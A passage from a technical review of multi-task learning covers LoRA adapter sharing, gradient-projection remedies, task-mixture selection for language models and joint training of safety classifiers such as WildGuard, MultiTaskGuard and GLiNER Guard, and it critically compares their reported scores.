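| 32 | 0.712 ± 0.010 | 0.722 ± 0.003 | 0.727 ± 0.003 |
| 64 | 0.715 ± 0.011 | 0.720 ± 0.005 | 0.730 ± 0.005 |

Separate adapters did better, but by at most 0.015, and several of the intervals overlap. From rank 16 upwards, private adapters also scored higher than clustered ones, so there is no sign that similar tasks gained from sharing.

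The shared adapter's score barely changed as its rank rose from 2 to 64. Khan's theory predicts that a shared adapter will stop improving early because its capacity grows slowly with rank. But eight private adapters of rank 1 did at least as well as a shared adapter of rank 64, which a simple shortage of rank can't explain.

A second experiment points more clearly to training. The tasks were to detect 12 emotions in the same set of online comments. At a total rank of 8, the average AUC was 0.708 ± 0.030 with a shared adapter and 0.821 ± 0.011 with clusters. Random clusters reached 0.800, which was not significantly worse (p = 0.089), so splitting up the tasks mattered more than how Khan grouped them. In a separate set of runs, a shared adapter of rank 8 scored 0.702 ± 0.081 with the plain sum and 0.904 ± 0.003 with PCGrad. The adapter had the same capacity in both cases, and with PCGrad it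 scored well above the clusters. The wide interval for the plain sum suggests unstable training, which better settings might have fixed.

Rank mattered more in *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trained RoBERTa-base on three large GLUE tasks. A shared adapter's average score rose from 87.8 at rank 4 to 89.2 at rank 32, while separate adapters of rank 8 averaged 89.9. At rank 8, applying orthogonal gradient projection separately to the adapter matrices A and B raised the shared score from 88.4 to 89.6, which recovers 80% of the gap to separate adapters (the abstract gives 95%). The gain from projection shrank from 1.3 points at rank 4 to 0.7 at rank 32, as one would expect if low rank makes conflicts worse, but the paper gives no confidence intervals.

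### Tasks with different inputs

Two tasks can need almost the same weights and still interfere with each other. Wu and colleagues studied this in linear models with a shared layer of width 1, which is too narrow for the model to learn the tasks independently. Whether the tasks interfere then depends on the covariance of each task's inputs, meaning which inputs vary a lot and which vary together.

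Suppose the source task's comments contain many threats and few insults, while the target task's contain many insults and few threats. The source data then determine the weight for threats precisely but leave the weight for insults, which matters most to the target task, uncertain. With a shared layer of width 1, the source task's errors about insults also affect the target task.

In a simulation, Wu and colleagues gave the source and target tasks very similar true weights, with a cosine of 0.96. In each task's data, a tenth of the inputs varied far more than the rest. Joint training helped the target when the same inputs varied most in both tasks, but when different inputs did, it hurt the target at first and helped only once the source had many more examples. The source task's true weights were the same in both cases, so only the inputs can explain the difference.

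Wu and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let φ be the angle between the two tasks' true weights. Let κ be the target's condition number, which is the ratio of the widest to the narrowest spread of its inputs over all directions. Let e be the ratio of noise to signal in the target's labels, and let c = κ sin φ. If c is at most ⅓ and the source has enough examples, the relative error in the target's weights is, with high probability, at most

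6c + e/(1 − 3c)

With sin φ = 0.001, κ = 10 and e = 0.05, this is 0.11. With κ = 100 it is 0.67, so a tiny difference between tasks can matter when the inputs are unevenly spread. The number of source examples needed also grows with the square of the source's condition number. The theorem covers only very similar tasks. In the simulation, sin φ was 0.28, which is too large for a useful guarantee at any κ.

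The proposed remedy is to give each task a trainable matrix that transforms its inputs before they reach the shared layers. This raised BERT-large's average score on five GLUE tasks by 2.35%, and it raised accuracy on 13 of 15 pairs of text-classification tasks. Part of the gain may come from giving each task parameters of its own rather than from better-matched inputs.

### Clean and noisy auxiliary tasks

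Label noise also affects whether an auxiliary task helps or hurts. *Generalization in multitask deep neural classifiers* (Lee and Ndirango, 2019) analyses this with methods from statistical physics. Two teacher networks produced noisy labels for a main and an auxiliary task, and a student network with a shared layer learned both. The paper defines relatedness by the angle between the teachers' input directions, with 1 meaning that the directions coincide and 0 that they are at right angles.

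They measured the benefit of joint training as the single-task student's lowest main-task loss minus the jointly trained student's. In the simplest case, their upper limit on this benefit is the product of two factors. The first is the change that joint training makes to the strength of the signal the student learns for the main task, which can be negative. The second depends on how far the single-task student falls short. With plenty of main-task data, the second factor goes to zero, and so does any benefit.

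They then varied relatedness, noise and the amount of data in simulations with ten classes.

| Auxiliary task | Clean labels | Noisy labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Related | Helps most | Helps less |
| Unrelated | Hurts | Has little effect |

A likely reason for the harm is that clean labels pull the shared layer consistently towards features the main task cannot use, whereas the pull of noisy labels largely averages out. More data from a clean, unrelated task made the harm worse. The main task also needed enough data of its own, since the student gained nothing with only 100 examples of each task. Deeper ReLU networks followed the same pattern but generally benefited less, so they needed more closely related tasks to gain as much.

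The simplified theory predicts no effect for exactly unrelated tasks, but harm appeared in the simulations. Lee and Ndirango explain this difference with a result for weakly related tasks, where clean auxiliary labels reduce the benefit. Engineers therefore can't assume that an auxiliary task is safe to add just because its labels are high quality.

### Do the remedies beat a plain sum?

Weighting each task's loss is the simplest remedy, and it helps most when the tasks differ in scale or label quality. When Wu and colleagues randomised 20% of one task's labels in pairs of chest X-ray tasks, a scheme that gives noisy tasks less weight raised AUC by an average of 1.0 point over equal weights.

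Private parameters deal with real conflicts between tasks, but they also reduce sharing. In *Can Small Heads Help?*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained networks on two partly related artificial tasks. Results on test data improved as the number of hidden layers in the model increased from none to five, then quickly got worse as it increased to nine. Wang and colleagues argue that large heads learn what the shared layers should have learned. Their solution is to add a second, very small head for each task during training and discard it afterwards. The small head can work only if the shared layers do most of the processing.

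Gradient projection and similar algorithms take more computation because they usually need a separate gradient for each task at every step. In 2022, Kurin et al. and Xin et al. concluded that such algorithms rarely beat a well-tuned weighted sum. Gama and Grassi tested this conclusion on harder problems, with a hyperparameter search for every method. In one comparison, they took the task weights a specialised algorithm had settled on and trained again with those weights fixed. They reported the results as average changes from the single-task baselines.

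| Problem | Tasks | Equal weights | Fixed weights | Best algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlapping digits | 2 | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes | 3 | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| Properties of molecules | 11 | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Equal weights did badly on all three problems, but well-chosen fixed weights came close to the best algorithm. The comparison slightly favours the algorithms because the last column shows the best of several. Good weights are hard to find. Gama and Grassi found theirs by running an algorithm first, and on the molecules a different set of fixed weights gave results from about −50% to −95%. *AutoScale* (2025) treats the computation needed for the search as the main open problem and proposes a way to find the weights within a single training run.

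Gama and Grassi suggest that the algorithms have a larger advantage when the tasks interfere more. They measured interference by the average cosine between each task's gradient and the mean gradient. The average was about 0.7 for the easier two-task problems, 0.45 for the street scenes and 0.3 for the molecules. But this measure depends on the number of tasks. For n gradients of equal length at right angles, the average cosine is 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two tasks, 0.58 for three and 0.30 for eleven. The ranking may therefore largely reflect how many tasks each problem has.

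None of these problems involves language. On language tasks, the results of Khan, who used PCGrad, and of Yang and colleagues favour projection, but neither used baselines as carefully tuned as Xin and colleagues'. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) studied language models trained towards several goals at once and found that some goals persistently improved at the expense of others. It proposes an algorithm that reduces this interference but only matched a plain weighted sum where the goals already improved together.

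## Which task combinations help in language systems

In a language system, the choice of extra tasks should matter a lot if they help through shared features, but little if they help by using up capacity. If shared features are the reason, a model that already has them should gain little from the extra tasks. Researchers have tested these explanations by holding the model fixed and changing the tasks, first with small recurrent taggers and later with pretrained models.

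### Pairs of tagging tasks

Bingel and Søgaard (2017), in *Identifying beneficial task relations for multi-task learning in deep neural networks*, trained a tagger on every pair of ten tasks, such as marking parts of speech, finding key phrases in scientific papers and predicting which words carry a hyperlink. Either task in a pair can be the main one, which gives 90 cases. The tasks shared one recurrent layer of 100 units, and each had its own head. The two-task models trained for twice as many batches as the single-task ones, so each task got about as much training as it did alone. Joint training improved the main task's F1 in 40 of the 90 cases.

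Bingel and Søgaard then tried to predict these gains from the single-task models. They described each task by 14 features, including its number of labels, the size of its dataset and the steepness of its loss curve at several points in training. A logistic regression on these features and their ratios predicted correctly in up to 78.5% of cases, compared with 55.5% for always predicting no gain. The loss curves were the most informative features. An auxiliary task was most likely to help when the main task's loss had levelled off 20% to 30% of the way through training and the auxiliary task's loss was still falling.

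They suspect that the main task was stuck at a poor solution in these cases and that the auxiliary task helped it escape. This would be a benefit to training itself, like the one Milanesio and colleagues saw when an auxiliary task helped more of their student networks get near the optimum. The evidence is indirect. All 90 cases come from the same ten tasks, and the researchers split them at random, so the regression could score well partly by learning which tasks usually gain. But the size of the main task's dataset had almost no predictive value, which counts against explanations based on overfitting, since models should overfit most on small datasets.

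Bingel and Søgaard also cite an earlier finding that networks with shared layers cannot fit random noise. If that is right, sharing reduces capacity, but that doesn't show that reduced capacity causes the gains, because all 90 two-task models shared a layer and 50 of them did not improve.

### Eleven tagging tasks at once

Changpinyo, Hu and Sha (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning for Sequence Tagging*, compared training on one task, on pairs of tasks and on all 11 of their tasks. They ran every configuration three times and counted a change only if two averages differed by more than 1.5 times the sum of their standard deviations. With a separate output layer for each task, adding a second task helped the main task in 30 of the 110 possible pairings and hurt it in 23. Training on all 11 tasks improved four of them, made four worse and left three without a clear change. Two other designs, in which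 the tasks also shared the output layer, each improved five tasks, but one made five worse and the other made four worse.

The task that gained most was finding multiword expressions, such as "cope with", for which there were only 2,723 training sentences. Its F1 depended heavily on the auxiliary task:

| Auxiliary task | Training sentences | Labels | F1 on multiword expressions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
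| None | – | – | 53.1 |
| Parts of speech | 12,543 | 17 | 60.0 |
| Division into phrases | 8,936 | 42 | 59.2 |
| Broad word senses | 2,723 | 212 | 58.8 |
| Names | 14,041 | 17 | 55.4 |
| Words that evoke a situation | 3,711 | 2 | 53.9 |
| Sentence compression | 880 | 2 | 53.9 |
| Hyperlinks | 2,000 | 2 | 53.1 |
| All ten other tasks | – | – | 61.4 |

These results favour shared features over crowding as the explanation. To divide a sentence into phrases, the network must find where phrases begin and end, and it must do the same for multiword expressions. The word-sense labels added 5.7 points without any new text, because they belong to the same sentences as the main task. Name-finding added only 2.3 points, although it had the most training data and so should have been among the best partners if crowding were the cause. The results don't entirely rule out crowding, because the three partners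 that brought no clear gain have two labels each and may use little capacity.

One task often helped another without benefiting in return. Training on part-of-speech tagging improved the detection of multiword expressions, but training on multiword expressions made part-of-speech tagging slightly worse. Sentence compression hurt seven of the ten other tasks and helped none. When Changpinyo and colleagues removed it from the joint training of all 11 tasks, five of the others improved.

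They also trained each task with only the tasks that had improved it in pairwise training. Six tasks then beat their single-task baselines and none fell below. They used test scores to choose the combinations, so an engineer who had to choose in advance would probably get worse results.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. The taggers started with general-purpose word vectors and had to learn almost everything else about language from a few thousand sentences per task. A pretrained model has already learned most of that before fine-tuning.

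### What joint training adds to a pretrained model

Raffel and colleagues' experiments with T5 show how much this changes. Pretraining for T5 means filling in gaps in unlabelled web text, and the usual next step is fine-tuning on one task. Raffel and colleagues tried mixing the labelled tasks into the pretraining, with and without fine-tuning afterwards. (GLUE is the average described earlier, SQuAD tests reading comprehension, and higher is better throughout.)

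| First stage | Then fine-tuned on the tested task? | GLUE | SQuAD | English to French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlabelled text | Yes | 83.3 | 80.9 | 39.8 |
| Unlabelled text and all tasks | No | 81.4 | 79.8 | 36.3 |
| Unlabelled text and all tasks | Yes | 83.1 | 80.3 | 39.8 |
| Unlabelled text and all tasks but the tested one | Yes | 82.0 | 80.0 | 39.8 |
| All tasks, no unlabelled text | Yes | 79.9 | 77.4 | 40.1 |

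Adding the labelled tasks did not improve results on these tests, whereas removing the unlabelled text lowered scores on GLUE and SQuAD by about 3 points. The shared-features account predicts this if filling in gaps already teaches the features the tasks share. Translation into French was the only task here that did not get worse without the unlabelled text, which also fits the account, since pretraining on English text can't teach much French.

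The poor results without fine-tuning are partly due to imbalance between tasks in the training data. No single mixture suited both translation into French and SuperGLUE. Translation kept improving as Raffel and colleagues raised the cap on dataset size, which gave it a larger share of the training, while SuperGLUE results were best with the lowest cap they tried.

*ExT5* tests in more detail which kinds of task combine well. The researchers sorted 24 datasets into eight families, such as summarisation and commonsense reasoning, and fine-tuned T5 on every pair of families. Because the second family took half of the training steps, they made two comparisons. Adding a second family hurt performance on the main one in 38 of 56 cases when total training was equal, but in only 21 when training on the main family was equal. The other 17 losses therefore came from less training on the main family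 rather than from conflict with the added one.

As with the taggers, the effect depended on the direction of transfer. Training on questions that the model must answer from memory raised its reading comprehension score from 65.6 to 66.4, but training on reading comprehension lowered its score on those questions from 20.0 to 10.3. One plausible reason is that reading comprehension rewards copying the answer from a passage, and questions answered from memory have no passage to copy from.

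### More tasks and unfamiliar tasks

The researchers then used these results to choose a pretraining mixture. They kept the four families that had helped the others most, mixed them with unlabelled text, and fine-tuned the resulting model on SuperGLUE.

| Labelled tasks in pretraining | SuperGLUE score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 76.1 |
| 48, from the four most helpful families | 76.4 |
| 55, chosen at random (average of three draws) | 77.0 |
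| All 107 | 79.9 |

The careful selection did no better than a random one, and training on all 107 tasks did best. *ExT5* takes this as a reason to add tasks rather than search for the ideal subset. But the full collection includes the SuperGLUE tasks themselves, and a random half would usually contain only some of them. The 55-task models also seem to have been trained for less time than the 107-task model. Variety may therefore explain less of the jump to 79.9 than it appears to. Training on labelled tasks without any unlabelled text again did much worse.

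Some of the strongest evidence for training on many tasks comes from testing models on kinds of task they never trained on, which is harder than generalising to new examples of a familiar task. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter language model on more than 60 datasets, phrasing each example as an instruction, such as a request to translate a sentence. They called the resulting model FLAN. To test it on an unseen kind of task, they left every dataset of that kind out of the fine-tuning.

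One FLAN experiment held out three kinds of task and trained the model on one to seven others. The average score on the held-out tasks rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and showed no sign of levelling off. Scores were much lower when the model was trained on bare inputs and outputs without instructions. FLAN beat the original model on only three of seven tasks that were already phrased as continuing a text. These results suggest that training on many tasks mostly taught the model to recognise from an instruction which of its abilities to use. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports that a similar model, T0, often beat models many times its size on unseen tasks, and that including many differently worded prompts was also important.

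Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with five model sizes. Fine-tuning on about 40 tasks improved performance on unseen tasks in models with 68 billion parameters or more, and reduced it in models with 8 billion or fewer. They suggest that the training tasks might fill a small model's whole capacity, leaving none for new tasks. They did not test this, for example by checking whether training a small model on fewer tasks removed the harm.

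### Choosing tasks for an instruction mixture

Scores that rise with the number of tasks are weaker evidence that variety helps than they seem, because the average can rise even when one of the tasks hurts. Suppose that adding task A changes accuracy on the main task by 5 points, B by 3 and C by −6, and that these effects add. The average change is 0.7 points over the mixtures with one added task, 1.3 over those with two, and 2 with all three. Average accuracy rises with the number of tasks, but the best mixture is A and B without C, which gains 8 points.

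Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, prove a general version of this point. Suppose we model the accuracy on a main task as

y = μ + Σ β_S z_S + γd

where z_S is 1 if task S is in the mixture and 0 otherwise, β_S is the effect of S, and γ is a bonus for each of the d tasks. Because d is the sum of the z_S, adding 1 to every β_S and subtracting 1 from γ leaves every prediction unchanged. No amount of data can then separate a benefit of having more tasks from the average benefit of the tasks themselves.

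Researchers measured the effects of combining tasks in 751 fine-tuning runs, most of them on material from 110 scientific papers about motor control. A language model turned passages from the papers into eight types of task, including definitions, multiple choice, questions that combine several facts, and critiques of method. Each run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among the chosen tasks, with none from the task under test. For Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, which tasks were used explained 77% of the variation in accuracy on mixtures not used in the fit, and how many were used explained 11%.

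Compared with the untuned model, training on all seven other tasks raised accuracy only from 20% to 22% on multi-fact questions and from 7% to 8% on critiques. Training on only the tasks that a fitted model marked as helpful raised accuracy to 34% and 16%, respectively. Most of the gain on multi-fact questions came from leaving out critiques, because training on critiques in place of an average task lowered accuracy by almost 10 points. Effects were also one-sided, since training on definitions helped with multi-fact questions, but training on multi-fact questions made definitions slightly worse.

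Choosing tasks by their similarity to the main task gave results 3 to 16 points lower on these two tasks for the two larger models. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent cases where one task helps or harms another but not the reverse. Selection by similarity also often included the most harmful task in the mixture. Caruana found another form of this problem with correlated labels.

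Some of the effects may be changes in the style of the answers, because a program counted an answer as correct if it was close enough to a reference answer written by another language model. When Siboni and Rostami compared only one-sentence answers, the two largest gains remained, but two others disappeared or reversed. The selected mixtures also scored on average 2.4 points lower than the full mixture on the remaining tasks. Results on a second, smaller body of text were unclear.

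A selected mixture can still include many tasks. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) describes a method that sets the share of each of 309 instruction tasks, and its main mixture kept 206 of them. A related paper, *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* (2025), reports that 50,000 examples chosen this way often beat 100,000 chosen by simpler rules on mathematics and reasoning tests.

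It is easiest to see how much individual tasks matter in a small artificial setting. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on up to 16 whole-number tasks, such as multiplication and reversing digits. They then fine-tuned each model on 20 examples of a new task, finding the number before a given one.

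| Tasks in the first stage | Exact answers on the new task |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.3% |
| 8, including finding the next number | 72% |
| The same 8 without finding the next number | 17% |
| 16 | 21% |
| 16, with twice as much training | 36% |

Adding one closely related task produced most of the benefit, although the results varied widely across the three random seeds. Every model except the one in the last row trained for the same number of steps, so training on 16 tasks left fewer steps for each. Doubling the training recovered only part of the lost performance, so interference between tasks or the small network's limited capacity may also have contributed.

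Meng and colleagues trained linear probes to read properties of the numbers that had not been used as training tasks. The probes explained 20% of the variation when the model was trained on one task and 37% when it was trained on 16. Training on more tasks can therefore put more information into a representation without making the model better at a particular new task.

### Longer inputs from a related task

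Besides improving accuracy, an auxiliary task can extend the range of inputs that a transformer handles, as Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Extrapolation by Association*. A small transformer that learns to add numbers of up to 16 digits usually fails on longer ones. When they trained one on addition up to 16 digits together with related tasks up to 32 digits, it could add numbers of close to 32 digits in the best runs.

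One pair of auxiliary tasks splits addition into parts. For 27 + 15, the first task is to add each column without carrying, which gives 32, and the second is to mark where a carry occurs. The main task combines them to get 42. Training on only one of these auxiliary tasks helped less than training on both, and the column sums helped more than the carries. Subtraction also worked as an auxiliary task.

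Auxiliary tasks with longer inputs helped only when they had steps in common with the main task, which is also how the shared-features account defines relatedness. When the auxiliary task was to copy the first of two long numbers, in the same format as addition, the model still failed at addition beyond 16 digits. Learning to reverse long strings did not help it copy long strings either. But training on two auxiliary tasks, reversing long strings and changing their case, did help with a main task that combines the two operations.

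Cai and colleagues looked for this sharing inside the network. A transformer has many attention heads, units that select which earlier parts of the text to use (unrelated to task heads). They replaced each attention head's output in turn with its average value and measured how much accuracy fell on each task. For related tasks, checkpoints that relied on the same attention heads for both tasks tended to do better on long inputs. Addition and copying showed no such pattern. The link between shared heads and accuracy is a correlation, but a generic penalty or a loss of capacity would give no reason to expect it.

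Transfer was unreliable. Some random seeds produced none, and accuracy on inputs of length 17 to 32 rose and fell during training. Transfer worked best when the auxiliary inputs were no more than about twice as long as the main ones.

Pretraining had an effect similar to training on a related auxiliary task. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of SmolLM, a model with 360 million parameters, on addition and on finding paths through mazes. The later the checkpoint, the better the fine-tuned model handled inputs longer than those in its fine-tuning data. The model had evidently learned procedures from ordinary text and code that carried over to tasks it could not do before fine-tuning.

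### Can capacity still be scarce in a large model?

Capacity could in principle explain why extra tasks help, why they hurt, or both, but it is a poor explanation of the benefit in large models. A model with billions of parameters can memorise a small fine-tuning dataset many times over, so one more task is unlikely to use up the spare parameters. If extra tasks helped by using up capacity, the benefit would also shrink as models grow, and FLAN showed the opposite. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which larger networks were also more likely to benefit from multi-task training.

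If the total number of training steps is fixed, adding a task can limit overfitting in a large model because it leaves fewer steps for the main task, much like stopping early. Comparing the multitask model with a single-task model trained for the same number of main-task steps would show how much of any improvement comes from this effect.

Whether training on several tasks helps or harms a model seems to depend mainly on the tasks and their data. Limited capacity is a more plausible explanation for harm than for help, and Wei and colleagues suggested it for small models. But if it were the usual cause, harm should fade as models grow. Siboni and Rostami repeated their measurements on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and training on critiques lowered accuracy on multi-fact questions by 9 to 12 points at every size. Training mixtures chosen with the largest model also beat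 the full mixture in 11 of 12 tests on the smaller models.

That experiment trained all the models through LoRA adapters of rank 16, so the larger models had more parameters but their updates were limited to the same rank. The LoRA experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on how much a higher rank reduces interference. Repeating the measurements with all parameters trainable would separate the effect of model size from the effect of update capacity.

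The main constraint in these experiments was often the training budget. Too little training explains 17 of the 38 losses between task families in *ExT5* and part of the loss with 16 number tasks. More training can reduce these losses, but it does not help when two tasks need incompatible behaviour.

Pretraining also changes which tasks are worth adding. Joint training adds little when the main task has plenty of data and depends on features the model has already learned from ordinary text, as in most of T5's tests. It can still help a lot when the main task has little data and a closely related task has far more, as with RTE and MNLI in MT-DNN.

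## Training one classifier on several safety labels

Safety labels seem well suited to joint training. A model that recognises a request for a bomb recipe needs much of the same knowledge as one that recognises the recipe itself, and a safety dataset may have many more examples of one label than of another. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested joint training with a guard model that decides whether a user's prompt is harmful, whether the chatbot's response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

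### How the three labels overlap

In one training example, a user asks "How do I cut through the noise to find the truth?" and the chatbot declines, saying this might involve getting around the protection on someone's information. The labels for this exchange are in the first column, beside those for three other typical cases.

| | Harmless question, refused | Harmless question, answered | Harmful request, refused | Harmful request, carried out |
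| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful prompt? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Harmful response? | No | No | No | Yes |

When the prompt is harmful, refusal and response harm are nearly opposites, so each label says a lot about the other. When the prompt is harmless, the response is usually harmless whether or not the chatbot refuses, and the response-harm label says nothing about refusal. Rao and colleagues demonstrated this with Llama Guard 2, which has no refusal label, by counting every response that it judged safe as a refusal. On XSTest-Resp, a set of responses to prompts that test for excessive caution, its F1 on refusals was 85.0 for harmful prompts but only 64.1 overall. (F1 is on a scale from 0 to 100 here.)

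Even when a prompt is harmful, the refusal label also doesn't determine whether the response is labelled harmful. The annotation guidelines count a response as a refusal if it declines only part of the request, so a refusal can contain harmful material. A response can also comply without being harmful, as when a chatbot is asked how to make a bomb and explains how to make a bath bomb.

To tell whether a response is a refusal, the model has to work out what the user asked for, and it has to do the same to judge whether the prompt is harmful. The tasks therefore share intermediate steps, which is what relatedness means on the shared-features account. Averaging out independent labelling mistakes is a less likely source of benefit, because GPT-4 assigned all three labels on much of the synthetic data and its mistakes may not be independent. When Rao and colleagues checked 500 examples, GPT-4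 agreed with human annotators on 92% of the prompt-harm labels, 95% of the refusal labels and 82% of the response-harm labels, which makes response harm the noisiest of the three.

### WildGuard and its single-task versions

WildGuard is a version of Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 86,759 examples. Every example has a prompt, and 37,976 also have a response. The model reads the prompt and any response, then writes its answers on prompt harm, refusal and response harm, in that order. For comparison, Rao and colleagues fine-tuned three single-task models on the same data, one for each question. The scores are F1, and figures in brackets come from the paper's appendix where it differs from the main table.

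| Task | Test | Joint model | Single-task model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt harm | Five public tests, average | 86.1 | 86.0 (87.0) |
| Prompt harm | WildGuardTest, adversarial prompts | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Prompt harm | WildGuardTest, all prompts | 88.9 | 89.2 (88.2) |
| Response harm | Four public tests, average | 82.4 | 76.4 |
| Response harm | WildGuardTest, adversarial prompts | 68.4 | 67.2 |
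| Response harm | WildGuardTest, all prompts | 75.4 | 74.8 |
| Refusal | XSTest-Resp | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| Refusal | WildGuardTest, adversarial prompts | 88.5 | 87.0 |
| Refusal | WildGuardTest, all prompts | 88.6 | 87.3 (87.1) |

WildGuardTest is the researchers' own test set, labelled by human annotators. Its adversarial prompts are written in the style of jailbreaks, though some are harmless.

Rao and colleagues report that the joint model outperformed the single-task models everywhere except on refusals in XSTest-Resp, where it trailed by half a point, or about two of the 449 responses. Their figures show that it also scored lower on at least one other measure. The single-task model's scores on the five public prompt tests average 87.0, which matches the appendix and is 0.9 points above the joint model's average. On WildGuardTest as a whole, the appendix's single-task score of 88.2 fits the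 detailed results better than 89.2 does, so the joint model probably scored higher there.

Eight of the nine differences are at most 1.5 points, and Rao and colleagues report no repeated runs. Their closest measure of chance variation is a comparison of joint models trained from six different base models. F1 ranged from 85.9 to 87.0 on the public prompt tests and from 86.6 to 90.1 on refusals in WildGuardTest. These ranges show that modest changes to the set-up can move the scores by as much as joint training did, although changing the base model is not the same as changing the random seed. The results on prompt harm and refusal are best read as a tie.

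### Why response harm improved

The six-point gain on public tests of response harm is harder to attribute to chance, because even the lowest score from the six base models, 78.8, is above the single-task model's 76.4. Another experiment by Rao and colleagues suggests where the gain comes from. They retrained the joint model without 9,491 prompts that annotators had written for earlier datasets.

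| Public test of response harm | Joint model | Single-task model | Joint model without annotators' prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 86.3 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| SafeRLHF | 64.2 | 57.5 | 56.8 |
| BeaverTails | 84.4 | 78.5 | 79.6 |
| XSTest-Resp | 94.7 | 82.6 | 81.8 |
| Average | 82.4 | 76.4 | 76.4 |

The annotators' prompts have no responses attached, so a model trained only on response harm can't learn from them. The joint model can learn from their prompt-harm labels. When trained without those labels, it lost its whole gain over the single-task model and scored almost the same as that model on each test.

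This is good evidence that the advantage came from shared features rather than reduced capacity. The retrained model still had three tasks, which should have used up roughly as much capacity as before, but it lost its advantage without the 11% of examples that were informative about a related task. The result also resembles the one in MT-DNN, where RTE, which has less data, gained from MNLI, which has more.

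Some of the improvement may come from test prompts that resemble the training prompts, rather than from better detection of harm. The annotators' prompts come from collections published by Anthropic, one of which also supplied many of the prompts in BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. This shared source can't explain the 12-point gain on XSTest-Resp, but that set is small, with only 446 responses that have a harm label, 78 of them in the smaller class.

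The order of the answers might also matter. A language model's later words depend on its earlier ones, so when WildGuard classifies response harm, it can use its answers about the prompt and the refusal, which a single-task model doesn't have. But the retrained model gave its answers in the same order and still lost the gain, so the order is not enough on its own. Attaching three separate heads to the model would show whether the order contributes at all.

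### MultiTaskGuard and TaskGuard

A later comparison found larger benefits, but it changed more than the number of tasks. In *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) built small classifiers that decide whether a prompt breaks a stated policy, such as a ban on financial advice. Each TaskGuard model learns one policy from at most 5,000 examples. MultiTaskGuard first trains on a million synthetic examples covering 251,000 policies, all generated by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It is then fine-tuned on fewer than 1,000 examples for the policy at hand, so its scores do not isolate the effect of joint training.

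O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, RoBERTa-large and the multilingual text encoder E5, on either synthetic or real examples. The table gives average F1 scores, including those for UniGuard, a third kind of model, made by merging the other two kinds.

| Tests | Base model | Fine-tuning data | TaskGuard | MultiTaskGuard | UniGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven public | E5 | Synthetic | 82.0 | 90.5 | 90.8 |
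| Seven public | E5 | Real | 84.2 | 90.3 | 90.6 |
| Six public | RoBERTa | Synthetic | 57.9 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| Six public | RoBERTa | Real | 56.5 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| DynaGuardrail (four policies) | – | Synthetic | 86.2 | 88.5 | 89.5 |

The paper reports 87.3 as TaskGuard's average on DynaGuardrail, the company's own benchmark, but the four scores it is based on average 86.2. TaskGuard scored highest on a few individual tests, leading by 1.0 point on prompt injection in DynaGuardrail and by 1.6 points on BeaverTails with E5 and synthetic data.

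Model merging hardly affects the comparison. UniGuard combines the weights of trained TaskGuard and MultiTaskGuard models, using a search to find the mixture with the best F1 on separate validation data. Merging added at most one point to MultiTaskGuard's average, and MultiTaskGuard's own scores don't depend on merging.

The synthetic data is a much bigger problem, because MultiTaskGuard trains on at least 200 times as many examples as a TaskGuard model. Fine-tuning both on real data cut MultiTaskGuard's advantage with E5 from 8.5 to 6.1 points, but it had already trained on its million synthetic examples. MultiTaskGuard also reads a description of the policy with each prompt, and two extra loss terms train it to predict hidden words and to give the same answer when the input changes slightly. Any of these differences could raise its scores even if learning several tasks didn't help. A fairer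 baseline would have used the same losses and input format, and trained on a million examples of a single policy.

The input format also raises doubt, because each input in the joint stage includes a generated explanation of the verdict. In the paper's example, the explanation explicitly states that the prompt is unsafe. A deployed classifier would not have this explanation, and the method section does not describe what replaces it.

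The baselines also look unstable. On one toxicity test, TaskGuard scored 90.0 with E5 and 16.0 with RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on synthetic data. MultiTaskGuard scored 98.1 and 35.8. The gap between these two established encoders is much larger than the effect of the extra tasks, and it suggests that some of the models had not trained properly.

MultiTaskGuard adapted to new policies with little fine-tuning. On DynaGuardrail it needed about one pass through the fine-tuning data, compared with eight for TaskGuard, and it was nearly as accurate with no fine-tuning for the policy. On average it even did better when only its classification layer was trained. Baxter's theory predicts this for features learned from many tasks, but training on many similar examples could have the same effect, even if they all belonged to one task.

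### Adding more kinds of label

Engineers have since trained single small models on many more labels. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a family of encoders with 145 to 209 million parameters on 467,273 examples. Each example has up to six kinds of label: safety, type of attack, category of harm, the user's intent, tone, and the location of personal data such as names and addresses. Only 108,702 examples have the personal-data labels.

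The largest version of GLiNER Guard averaged an F1 of 76.9 on five safety tests, compared with 80.9 for the far larger WildGuard. GLiNER2, the general-purpose model it was trained from, scored 66.6. So one small encoder can learn all six kinds of label and still be a useful safety classifier. Minko and colleagues don't show whether the labels help one another, because they don't compare GLiNER Guard with the same encoder trained on safety labels alone. The gain over GLiNER2 could come entirely from the safety examples. They suggest that safety classification and finding personal data share useful representations instead of competing for capacity, but they don't test this.

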